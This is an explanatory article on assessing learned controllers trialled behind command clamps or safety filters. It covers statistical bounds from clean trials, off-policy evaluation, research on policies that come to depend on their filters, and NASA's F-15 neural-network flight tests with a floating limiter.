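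In that example the car stays the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) also covers a change of version. In one of its cases, version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor is 80% sure that version B is safer. B still needs a lot more testing before the assessor can make a very strong safety claim for it. Operators who widen a clamp usually can't say that the new version is probably safer.

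During a trial, operators may watch closely and step in early, so some shifts may avoid contact with the clamps only because an operator intervened. After months of success, operators may be slower to step in. A cautious analyst can therefore count every shift with a manual intervention as a contact shift. If six shifts had contact and five others had interventions, counting all eleven would raise the ceiling from 2% to 3.7%.

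If the policy retrains every week, its latest version has run for at most 21 shifts, and the rule of three gives a limit of 13% instead of 1%. With wider clamps, it would also have trained on different data and become a different policy. Freezing the policy for the length of the trial avoids both problems.

If Monday's night shift had clamp contact, wider clamps might have changed the plant's starting state on Tuesday morning. Tuesday's shift could then have gone differently even though its log shows no contact. In a stable loop with a time constant of one hour, less than 1% of the difference remains after five hours, so the analyst can treat shifts that begin soon after a contact as contact shifts. In a heating network with a large heat store, the difference could last for days.

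For an optimiser with built-in limits, the definition of contact has to be broad enough to include any limit that is active anywhere in the controller's plan. A predictive controller that predicts it will reach a limit at three in the afternoon may start cooling at noon. Wider limits would then change its noon command, even though no limit is active at noon.

### Why the contact-free shifts are the easy ones

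There was contact in 240 of the 300 shifts, and the policy really was in control in the other 60. All 60 were clean, so analysing them alone gives a limit of 5% by the rule of three, which looks much better than 84%.

But the 60 contact-free shifts are not a random sample. If the policy hits its clamps in hot weather, removing the contact shifts removes the hot weather. Suppose all 240 contact shifts were hot and the other 60 were mild, and that with wider clamps the policy would have failed in half of the hot shifts and none of the mild ones. The true failure rate with wider clamps would be 40%, but the estimate from the contact-free shifts would be zero. A trial 100 times as long would give the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

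Weather is one problem. Another is that the policy's own proposals determine which shifts count, since the analysis excludes any shift in which it proposed something extreme. A policy that is dangerous only when it makes large moves will therefore have a clean record on shifts without clamp contact, however dangerous it is.

The contact-rate bound uses the same 60 shifts, but divides by all 300. If 3 of the 60 had failed, the lower end of the bound would be 3/300, or 1%, rather than 3/60, or 5%. The 5% figure is a fair estimate of the failure rate in shifts where the policy stays inside its clamps, so an operator may want to know it.

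Splitting the log into hours instead of shifts also produces more contact-free periods, because one long block of saturation affects a smaller share of the hours than of the shifts. However, the hours after the block start from a state that the limiter helped to create, so the problem with starting states gets worse.

### Estimating one policy from another's data

The general problem is to estimate how one policy would have performed using data collected under another. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and their usual method is reweighting. Suppose a controller chose 44°F on a random 80% of days and 46°F on the rest, and an engineer wants to know what it would cost to choose each setting on half the days. Each 44°F day counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and each 46°F day counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The weighted average is then correct apart from random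 error. The method fails for a policy that sometimes chooses 49°F, because the log has no 49°F days to weight and the formula would divide by zero.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study this situation, in which the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. They measure it by the probability that the new policy picks such an action. For single decisions by a policy behind a limiter, this probability is the fraction of time saturated. They prove that, even with unlimited data, a learner relying on reweighting can end up with a policy that falls short of the best one by the largest such probability among the candidate policies, multiplied by the full range of rewards.

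Reweighting effectively gives the missing actions a reward of zero. In one experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted all rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. This doesn't change which policy is best, but plain reweighting performed much worse because zero was now the best possible reward instead of the worst. Applying the method to failures in a clamped trial would give *q*, the lower end of the contact-rate bound, because it would count every contact shift as a success.

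The researchers compared three remedies on an image-classification data set and a set of credit-card records. They converted the data into logs that showed the reward only for the action taken.

| Remedy | Equivalent for a clamped controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid actions missing from the data | Keep the clamps | Poor, probably because the best actions were often among those forbidden |
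| Fill in the missing rewards | Assume the worst beyond the clamps, or extrapolate with a fitted model | The fitted model tended to do better than the worst-case assumption, but performance fell as the model became less accurate |
| Allow only policies that seldom take missing actions | Choose or retrain a policy that seldom goes beyond the clamps | Among the best on both data sets, and unaffected by errors in the fitted model |

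Sachdeva and colleagues recommend the last remedy, which suits someone choosing between policies but is less useful to an operator who already has one. A policy that seldom goes beyond its clamps would also gain little from wider ones.

Their logging policies chose partly at random, whereas most controllers give the same command whenever the measurements are the same. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) study a similarly fixed scoring rule, which helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whether to release people before trial. The rule gives each type of case only one recommendation, so reweighting can't evaluate any other. Instead, they worked out all the outcomes consistent with the data and looked for a new rule that would do well in the worst case. When they gave little weight to new violent crimes, they could safely flag fewer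 people as high-risk, but when they gave those crimes a lot of weight, the method kept the existing rule. If failures are expensive, it may well keep an operator's existing clamp too.

Tamano (2025) notes in *DOLCE* that safety rules are a common reason for actions to be missing from the data, and uses earlier measurements to work around the gaps. An action that is never taken under today's conditions may still sometimes follow yesterday's. This might help with a cap that changes with the weather, say 46°F on humid days and 49°F on dry ones, provided the fitted model's error doesn't depend on today's conditions once yesterday's are known. It can't help with a fixed cap of 46°F, because 49°F never follows any conditions.

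Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, argue that when many actions are missing from old data, the data generally can't remove the resulting error. They use the old data where they can and try the missing actions live, as few times as possible. In a plant, trying those actions means running with wider clamps.

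### Bounds that assume smooth responses

The contact-rate bound is the same whether the operator raises a cap by half a degree or removes it entirely, so it is too pessimistic for small changes if the plant responds smoothly. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, give a general way to use this smoothness. They split a new policy's expected result into a part that the data can estimate and a part that they can't. If outcomes are known only to lie between 0 and 1, the second part lies between zero and the probability that the new policy takes an action missing from the data. With whole shifts as the unit and failure as the outcome, this is the contact-rate bound. They then assume that the average outcome changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between situations, which usually gives a much narrower range.

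Applied to the size of the command, the same assumption gives a simple bound for one step. If a unit of command changes the average outcome by at most *L*, removing the limiter changes it by at most

$$L\times F\times\bar e$$

If 30% of steps are saturated (*F*), the mean excess while saturated (*ē*) is 2, and the sensitivity *L* is 0.1, then the average difference is at most 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.06 in either direction.

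The conclusion depends on *L*, which has to hold beyond the clamp, where there are no data. In the previous section's humidity example, going from 46°F to 49°F led to a loss of 4, although each degree below the cap had saved 2. A smoothness bound with *L* = 2 would have allowed anything from a saving of 6 to a loss of 6, which includes the actual result. But if the humidity had cost 10 units per degree above 47°F instead of 5, the loss would have been 14, outside that range. Engineers therefore need to get *L* from physics or experience, not from a slope fitted to the trial. Khan and colleagues suggest varying *L*. If an operator could accept a difference of 0.15 in the example above, the conclusion holds for any *L* up to 0.25, and the engineers can discuss whether the plant might be more sensitive than that.

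Economists have used similar assumptions to evaluate untried treatments. *Policy Learning with New Treatments* (Higbee, 2022) uses an experiment in rural Kenya that offered households a connection to the electricity grid at 0, 15, 25 or 35 thousand shillings. Higbee assumed that demand falls as the price rises, and falls less steeply at higher prices. These assumptions were enough to choose among 15 prices, and the resulting policy assigned 97% of the population a price not in the experiment. But all 15 prices lay between 0 and 35 thousand, so there were data on both sides of every new one. Commands beyond a clamp have data on only one side, and the bounds keep widening with distance from the clamp.

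*Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) extends these bounds to cases in which something missing from the data influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In a plant, this could happen when an operator overrides the controller because of a strange noise that no sensor records.

Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for energy use or average temperature, but not for alarms and trips, where a slightly larger command can make an otherwise clean shift fail.

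### Why one-step bounds fail over a whole shift

The figure of 0.06 compares two commands given in the same state. After the first saturated step, a plant with wider clamps would be in a different state, so the policy would receive different measurements and could propose different commands, even at steps where the log shows no saturation.

For a linear plant and policy, the difference follows a simple rule. Let the plant be *x*(*t*+1) = *ax*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) plus any disturbance, and let the policy propose −*kx*. Write δ for the deviation without a clamp minus the recorded one, and *e* for the logged excess. Then

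$$\delta(t+1)=(a-k)\,\delta(t)+e(t)$$

Each excess adds to the difference, and the factor *a* − *k* determines whether earlier differences shrink or grow. In the unstable tank, *a* = 1 and *k* = 3, so the factor is −2. From the step where saturation begins, the two versions go as follows:

| Step | Recorded deviation, clamp ±0.2 | Deviation without a clamp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |
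| 4 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.08 | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 7 | −0.08 | −1.28 | −1.20 |

Here the one-step bound is 0.1 because the policy is always saturated, the mean excess is 0.1, and each unit of command moves the level by one unit. By step 7, the actual difference is 12 times the bound.

With the gentler policy *u* = −0.5*x*, the factor is 0.5 and the difference never exceeds twice the largest excess. A many-step bound is therefore possible if the loop is known to be stable without the clamp, but operators often run the trial to find out whether the loop is stable.

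Small errors can also build up in plants that look harmless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study policies that learn by copying an expert's commands. They construct plants that are stable both on their own and under the expert, and prove that any smooth, non-random imitator can make larger errors in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. In a simulation of one such plant, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. These are worst cases, and an ordinary chiller may behave very differently. The problem also goes away if the expert's data are spread widely enough, but a clamped trial tends to produce narrow data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025)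 also attributes the build-up of errors to the plant's sensitivity to small changes in its state or input.

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a November survey, reports that good bounds exist for single decisions. Finding the best possible bounds for whole runs is still an open problem when some of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the data, and multiplying one-step bounds together doesn't solve it. The survey suggests that conservation laws and other physical constraints could give tighter bounds than general smoothness assumptions, which seems promising for plants whose heat and mass balances engineers already know.

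Adding random variation inside the clamps doesn't solve the problem either. It makes reweighting possible for some policies, but Chen and colleagues show that the weights quickly become uneven as runs get longer. With a step every five minutes, a shift has 96 steps. If the average squared weight is 1.05 at each step and the steps are independent, the average squared weight for the whole shift is about 108, so 300 shifts provide about as much information as three.

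In clamped trials, a contact-free shift is possible under both limiters, so the old and new policies have possible runs in common. The survey is therefore too pessimistic when it states that the two sets of runs have essentially nothing in common if the new policy can make even one move that the old one never could. The contact-rate bound relies on these contact-free shifts, and it stays valid over any number of steps because it doesn't cover what happens after the first contact.

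### What a clean trial does test

Many problems with a newly installed controller have little to do with the width of its clamps. A sensor may drift, messages may arrive late, someone may have confused Celsius with Fahrenheit, or the software may crash after three weeks. A clean trial of 300 shifts is direct evidence about such problems, and most of that evidence still applies after the clamps are widened, because the sensors, network and software stay the same.

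A clean clamped trial also supports continuing with the same clamps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping. At each stage of deployment, assessors make a worst-case prediction for a limited period ahead, and safe driving during that period improves the next prediction. A plant could extend a clamped trial in the same way.

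The evidence about the fallback depends on how often it had to take over. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) counts how often an aircraft system needed to disengage a learned component and how often it succeeded, then estimates its reliability from those counts. If a plant's fallback took over 10 times in 300 shifts and worked every time, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 26% per takeover. Operators can lower that limit without moving the clamps by triggering takeovers deliberately, and 59 successes in a row would bring it to 5%. But these tests start only from states that the clamped plant reaches, and a building at 46°F is easier to take over than one at 49°F with the humidity already rising.

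The contact-free shifts are good evidence about routine control, which may be most of what the controller will do. The upper end of the bound also assumes that every shift with contact would have failed, which is hard to believe if the contacts were two-step delays at a rate clamp after a setpoint change. An engineer can reasonably expect a much lower figure, but that expectation comes from knowledge of the plant or from experiments that run the same policy with and without its limiter.

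## Experiments that compare policies with and without a limiter

Reinforcement-learning researchers have tested many policies with and without a limiter, mostly in simulation. Their limiters are usually safety filters, which change a command only when a model predicts that it would lead to an unsafe state. A fixed clamp at 46°F blocks a chilled-water setpoint of 49°F every day of the year, while a filter with a good model of the building's humidity would block it only on humid days.

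Suppose the tank from earlier sections has a filter that allows any command that keeps the next deviation within ±1, and otherwise applies the nearest command that does. The filter leaves the unstable policy *u* = −3*x* alone until the deviation reaches 0.64. The policy then outputs −1.92, the filter sends −1.64, and the deviation becomes −1. After that the level swings between −1 and 1 forever, and the filter corrects every command. With the ±0.2 clamp, the same policy swung only between −0.08 and 0.12, and the alarm stays silent in both cases.

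The logic of these experiments also applies to clamps, because with either limiter the result measures the policy and the limiter together. The numbers don't carry over, since a filter intervenes when its model predicts danger, while a clamp acts on any command that is too large or changes too fast. A filter can also steer the plant away from trouble, which a clamp can't do. And removing a filter completely is a more drastic change than relaxing a clamp by one step.

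### Random commands behind a filter

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) simulates a car that drives at a constant speed inside a 4-metre square. A circle in the middle is off limits, and the shortest route to the goal goes through it. The filter uses a learned network to score how safe each command is in the current state, and replaces any command that scores too low with the highest-scoring one.

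Over ten training runs, the policy without a filter completed 1.7% of its episodes safely and had an average return (total reward) of 46.4. With the filter, every episode was safe, but the average return fell to 7.1. Much of the higher return presumably came from driving through the forbidden circle, so the difference overstates how much the filter hurt performance.

The 1.7% and 100% results come from two systems that may not use the same policy. Sue and colleagues compare an "unconstrained task policy" with a filter and its "co-trained task policy", but never state that the two policies are the same network. They probably are, since the task policy and the filter learn side by side from shared data, and the task policy keeps learning after the car has entered the forbidden area.

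The researchers also put the filter in front of policies it had not been trained with. Policies from two standard learning algorithms were safe in every episode, as was a policy that chose its commands uniformly at random. Policies from a third learning algorithm were safe in 98.8% of episodes. The researchers attribute the few violations to randomness in the commands, which is a bit hard to reconcile with the random policy having no violations.

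This result is awkward for anyone who wants to judge a policy by its safety record behind a filter. Suppose an operator thinks that a policy is equally likely to be well trained or random, and both kinds always pass. After a thousand safe episodes, the odds are still even. The return might have separated the two, but the study gives only safety rates for these policies. In a plant, energy use or the size of the deviations could similarly be informative when the number of alarms isn't. (A later section uses a deliberately poor policy to check whether a trial can detect one.)

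The same study also tested an even simpler "policy" on hardware. A soft robotic limb followed a timed script of movements that ignored its sensors and would have bent it past its 30° limit. The filter kept the limb within that limit, but the researchers had to make the filter very cautious because their simulator's predictions were off by about 15°.

### Drones that need their filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compares policies trained with and without a filter. A simulated drone must fly a figure of eight, but the permitted area is 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would take the drone out of bounds. Fifty times a second, the filter computes 20 steps ahead and makes the smallest correction that leaves the drone a safe way to continue. The reward measures only how closely the drone follows the path, and the maximum return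 is 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Without the filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With the filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

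The policy in the top row lost 10% of its return when the filter was switched on. The filter repeatedly stopped it from crossing the limits, which made the flight jerky. Real drones had the same problem. Over five flights each, a policy trained without the filter scored 263.5 out of 375 with the filter on, while the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1.

The middle of the table matters more for clamped trials. The policies with correction penalties of 0.1 and 10 have almost the same return with the filter on, but when it is off, one can hardly follow the path while the other does as well as before on average. Nobody could have told from the filtered scores alone which policy depended on the filter.

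Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a policy can grow dependent on a filter it was trained with. They don't consider this a problem if the filter stays on, and they suggest penalising corrections to reduce the dependence. The table supports that advice, but with a penalty of 10, removing the filter raises the standard deviation of the return from 14 to 50, so some flights went much worse than the average suggests. Every kind of policy also broke the limits without the filter, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations.

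Filtering may not be the only cause of the dependence. These policies also began every training episode in a state that the filter had certified as safe, so they had little practice recovering from unsafe ones.

### How contact compares with dependence

Aerospace engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies and tested each one 100 times with a filter and 100 times without. In the main task, a spacecraft has to come within 20 metres of another at no more than 0.2 metres per second, under a speed limit that tightens as it approaches.

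Some of the filters switch to a backup controller when danger is near, and others make the smallest sufficient correction. They decide what is safe either by using a formula or by simulating the backup controller's path. Each row below averages the results of ten policies trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, on a two-dimensional version of the task. The step percentages are the average counts divided by the average episode length.

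| Training | Filter | Steps the filter changed | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over a speed limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter, penalty for interventions | Backup, formula | 0.2% | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| With the filter | Backup, formula | 69% | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| With the filter | Backup, simulation | 28% | 92% | 34% | 84% |
| With the filter | Correction, formula | 88% | 96% | 23% | 92% |
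| With the filter, penalty for interventions | Correction, formula | 39% | 93% | 80% | 39% |
| Without a filter, penalty for violations | Correction, formula | 17% | 68% | 69% | 0.2% |

Removing the filter made hardly any difference if it had rarely intervened. When it had intervened often, docking success could stay the same or collapse, so a high intervention rate alone was a poor predictor of docking success without the filter. The policies that docked 83% of the time without their filter were still unsafe, because they broke a speed limit on two steps out of three, which an operator counting only successful dockings would have missed.

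Among the policies trained with a filter, those with frequent interventions also sped frequently once the filter was off. In the bottom row, however, the filter changed 17% of the commands from policies that exceeded a limit on only 0.2% of steps without it. A filter can be overcautious, so its interventions don't always mean that the policy is bad.

Balancing a pendulum, a simpler task, allows a rough check of the contact-rate bound from the previous section. One group of PPO policies never triggered the filter in 1,000 test episodes, and without it they kept the pendulum up in every episode. A group trained with another algorithm triggered it 37 times, so at most 3.7% of the episodes had contact. Without the filter, that group's average episode length and its spread are consistent with a single failure in 1,000 episodes, well below 3.7%.

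The most extreme results come from the three-dimensional docking task with a filter that simulated ahead and made corrections. This filter intervened on almost every step. Hamilton and colleagues had trained three groups of policies behind it in different ways, and with it on, all three had the same docking rate (2.9%) and the same average return to four decimal places. Only the average size of the corrections differed noticeably (0.96, 0.77 and 5.36). The filter evidently determined all the actions, much as the clamp did for the tank.

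The same filter also made good policies fail. One group of policies, trained without a filter but with a penalty for violations, docked in 80% of episodes with the filter off and in 3% with it on. As with a tight clamp on an unstable plant, failure with the filter on was weak evidence against the policy.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes become dependent on the filter, partly by chance. Even in the rows with large drops, some of the ten policies coped without it, although they differed from the others only in random seed.

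A limiter can also take over when a policy learns only part of the control problem. The controller in *Learning When to Act* (2026) chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. In a pendulum task with the waiting time fixed, the policy learned only the command. The safeguard intervened on 80.6% of steps, and the result was essentially a standard linear controller.

### Why dependence develops

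Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, report one of the largest failures so far. They trained simulated robots to reach their goals without hitting each other or any obstacles, using a standard algorithm and a safety filter. When they removed the filter, there were collisions in 98% of episodes.

They give two reasons. The first is that many different unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected command, so all of these proposals earn the same reward. Suppose a robot's policy proposes driving into a wall, the filter steers the robot around it, and the robot reaches its goal. In the training data, the proposal to drive into the wall then earns the reward for reaching the goal. The critic in the chiller example had the same problem when it learned from proposed commands. The second reason is that the filter keeps the robots out of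 near-collisions, so the policy has no data on how to escape from one.

Gadipudi and colleagues have a remedy for each problem. They train the policy only on the commands that the robots actually carried out. They also invent near-collision states, run the filter on each one, and train the policy to copy its output, all without putting a robot in danger. When tested without a filter, the resulting policies that used only what each robot could sense nearby had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. By the rule of three, that puts their collision rate below about 0.17% in those scenes. Policies that could observe the whole scene had collisions in 7 to 8% of episodes in the most crowded scene.

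They also prove that copying errors need not build up, at least for robots whose velocity the policy sets directly. Let *h* be a robot's distance from the edge of its safety margin. At each step, the filter would allow *h* to shrink at a rate of at most α*h*. If the unfiltered policy exceeds this rate by no more than ν, a robot that starts outside the margin never intrudes into it by more than

$$\frac{\nu}{\alpha}$$

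With α = 2 per second and ν = 0.1 metres per second, for example, the intrusion is at most 5 centimetres, however long the robot runs. If the margin is 10 centimetres wide, there is no collision. It is hard to show that ν stays small in every state the robots reach without the filter, and the tests cover only some of those states.

This is the best evidence that engineers can prepare a policy to work without its limiter. But they retrained the policy to do this, so the version that passed without a filter was different from the version that had run behind one. The method also depends on a filter whose corrections are useful in dangerous states. A fixed clamp applies the same limits in every state, so a policy that copied it would learn only to stay between 40 and 46°F.

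### The case for leaving the filter on

Several researchers reply that dependence doesn't matter, because there is no need to remove the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough filter does not reduce long-run performance. Its ideal filter changes only commands that could take the plant out of the largest region in which it can be kept safe indefinitely.

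The best safe policy never issues a command that the filter would change, so it performs equally well with the filter on. No other policy can do better with the filter on, because the filter lets only safe commands through. The best achievable return is therefore the same with the filter as under a strict ban on unsafe commands. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy behind the filter loses no return, provided the same filter stays in place afterwards.

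That condition is essential. In the tank with a filter at ±1, suppose the best safe command at some moment takes the level exactly to −1. A policy that proposes this command and a policy that proposes −1,000 get the same result, so both are optimal by the theorem's standard. Without the filter, the first policy would still be safe, but the second would empty the tank.

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated car had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting anything. With a filter that simulated each command's consequences, the car committed no violations during training in any of the five runs per task, and its final return was at least as good as with the unfiltered methods. With a filter that relied on a learned safety score, it committed some violations, but fewer than with the unfiltered methods.

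A fixed clamp also blocks harmless commands, so it is not a filter of this kind, and the theorem does not cover the performance lost by blocking them. The theorem supports replacing a tight clamp with a permissive filter more than it supports keeping the clamp.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways to handle the filter during training. Engineers can treat it as part of the environment, so that the policy learns from its unfiltered proposals and their results, or build it into the policy as a final layer and train through it. Both approaches have the same best achievable performance, and for one family of algorithms they also produce identical training updates.

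With other algorithms, putting the filter in the environment makes the critic's estimates flat outside the safe range, and the policy can settle on unsafe proposals. Putting it inside the policy removes part of the training signal whenever the filter makes a correction. The researchers compared the two arrangements on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building that has to balance indoor temperature against electricity cost. With an algorithm of this kind, the environment version did better on all but the pendulum. With added penalties for corrections, the version with the filter inside the policy matched or beat it, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

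In Markgraf and colleagues' work, "building the filter into the policy" means that the filter stays in place at deployment as the last layer, correcting the output of the network before it. The phrase does not imply that the policy has learned to do without the filter. Without that layer, the network's raw proposals may be unsafe.

The most recent work explicitly pairs the policy with its filter. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy's reward has no safety term. The policy learns through the filter, adapts to its interventions, and goes into use with the filter attached. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with four-legged robots that play a touchdown game, in which a robot loses the match if it falls, causes a collision or steps out of bounds.

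Wu and colleagues also took four kinds of policy trained without the filter and added it afterwards. In the version of the game where one robot attacks and the other defends, the results were:

| Training | Win rate without the filter | Win rate with it | Safe episodes without the filter | Safe episodes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
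| Penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| With the filter throughout | not tested | 77.5% | not tested | 87.9% |

Adding the filter made three of the four policies safer, but three of the four also won less often. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves, which the filter interrupted. The policy trained with the filter learned to avoid such interruptions, and it also reached the line in seven of ten attacks against a human defender. The bottom row is missing this policy's results without the filter, so we can't tell whether it had become dependent on the filter from its win rate with the filter on.

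An operator whose plant has both a filter and a clamp can follow the advice to keep the filter while relaxing the clamp in steps. The filter will still block commands that its model predicts to be dangerous, but it can't protect against dangers the model leaves out. Luo and colleagues' facility managers had trouble listing their constraints, and a filter whose designers forgot about humidity would allow a command of 49°F even on the most humid day of the year.

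## NASA's F-15 neural network at its limits

Engineers can safely remove a safety filter in a simulator, but when they test a crewed aircraft they have to learn what they can with the limits in place. From 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the control laws in flight. The programme's engineers published unusually full records of what happened at the limits. They wanted a control system that could keep a damaged aircraft flyable, so they simulated damage. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* how the crews began with the mildest failures and worked up to the worst.

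The network did not fly the aircraft by itself. A conventional controller compared the aircraft's response to the stick with that of a reference model, a mathematical description of a well-behaved aircraft, and the network added corrections when the two differed. For pitch, roll and yaw separately, it multiplied a handful of inputs by weights and added up the results, so each weight worked much like a gain. The weights changed up to 80 times a second according to the rule

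$$\dot W=-G\,\big(Z\,B+L\,|Z|\,W\big)$$

Here *W* is a weight, *B* is its input, *Z* is a measure of the tracking error, *G* sets the speed of learning, and *L* pulls the weight back towards zero.

The engineers restricted this learning in two ways. They added a dead zone that made the network ignore small errors, so that it wouldn't keep adapting to a healthy aircraft. They set the dead zone at 120% of the errors they had observed when flying a healthy aircraft fairly aggressively in the simulator. They also limited the size of each weight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes write in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that the weight limits helped provide "a limited authority system" for the first flight tests.

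### The floating limiter

The network ran on a single computer with no backup. The engineers worried most about a runaway command to a control surface. Their first protection was an operating envelope. If the acceleration, roll rate or another measurement left its permitted range, the aircraft reverted to its conventional control laws.

Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, report that this protection acted too late after a simulated runaway pitch command. It disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. After a simulated runaway roll command, it never disengaged the network, because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

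A tight fixed clamp on the commands would have caught a runaway, but it would also have blocked the large, lasting corrections that a damaged aircraft needs. The engineers therefore used a window that moves with the network's command. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the rule for its upper edge *b* at step *n*:

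$$b_n=\min\big(s_n+w,\ \ b_{n-1}+r\,\delta t\big)$$

where *s* is the network's command, *w* is the room above it, *r* is the fastest speed at which the edge may rise, and δ*t* is the time step. The lower edge works the same way in the other direction. Small movements pass through at any speed, and a slow change carries the window along with it. A fast command that keeps pushing one way catches up with the edge, and then the following happens:

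1. The limiter holds the command at the edge, which moves only at speed *r*.
2. The network receives a signal to stop learning.
3. A persistence counter starts. If the command reverses, the counter goes back to zero.
4. If the counter reaches its limit, control reverts to the conventional laws.

The commands are angular accelerations, and Larson and colleagues tuned the settings for each axis in a simulator:

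| Axis | Room on each side, *w* (deg/s²) | Edge speed before a failure, *r* (deg/s³) | Edge speed once a tail surface has stuck at its normal position (deg/s³) | Time at the edge before reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 200 | 1 | 500 | 0.25 s |
| Pitch | 52 | 1 | 90 | 0.10 s |
| Yaw | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 s |

The limiter is tight at first because the network should have little to do on a healthy aircraft. After a simulated failure, the edge speeds change for three seconds while the aircraft settles, then change to the values in the fourth column.

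Suppose a pitch command runs away from zero to 200 deg/s² after a failure. By the formula, the limiter lets through 52 at once and about 61 a tenth of a second later, when control reverts. A command that climbs at 80 deg/s³ would never reach the moving edge, so the limiter also has a fixed outer limit, 300 for pitch, and crossing it disengages the network. The slow command would reach that limit in just under four seconds.

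This arrangement adds less delay than an ordinary rate clamp because it passes quick back-and-forth corrections unchanged if they are small enough. But the persistence counter can fail to detect an oscillation. The unstable tank policy from earlier sections reverses its command at every step, so a counter that requires several steps at the same edge would never disengage it.

### Runaway commands in simulation

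To test the limiter, Larson and colleagues simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a runaway command half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre gave 40 runs. When they had also made the aircraft less stable, its vertical acceleration peaked at about 2.5 g with the floating limiter and 11 g without it. The predicted load on the forward fuselage stayed well below 80% of the design limit with the limiter but exceeded 200% without it. With a stuck tail surface instead of reduced stability, vertical acceleration peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter and 8.5 g without it.

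These results are strong evidence, at least in simulation, that the limiter could contain a faulty network. They provide no information about how well a working network would control the aircraft with more authority.

The limiter also sometimes disengaged a network that was not faulty. In a few simulations with the largest failures, this happened during the manoeuvre or within a few time steps of switching the network on, usually because the pitch command had changed too fast. Larson and colleagues avoided this by replacing the scripted stick movements with recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's poor stability. Whether the limiter disengaged the same network could therefore depend on whether the stick movements came from a script or a pilot.

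Napolitano and colleagues found that faster detection generally meant more false alarms. They considered monitoring 36 signals, including the network's outputs and the sums of its weights. In one simulated failure only the output revealed the problem, and in another only the sum of the weights did. The team still reduced the list to six signals, the network's output and the tracking error on each axis, to make the system easier to validate.

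### The same weight at its limit in two tests

Most of the weights stayed within their limits in flight, but one pitch weight, WQ1, reached its limit of −0.5 in two series of tests. WQ1 multiplied the conventional controller's pitch command, so changing it changed the gain of the pitch loop.

In the tests by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, the left half of the horizontal tail was stuck. The two halves provide most of the control in both pitch and roll, so a pitch command produced half the usual pitching force and a good deal of unwanted roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easy the F-15 was to control. WQ1 generally reached its limit during this task.

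The network improved the pitch response. The frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly to the stick rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and one pilot said the aircraft felt less sluggish. But the response didn't match the reference model closely enough. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggested that a higher limit on WQ1 might improve the tracking.

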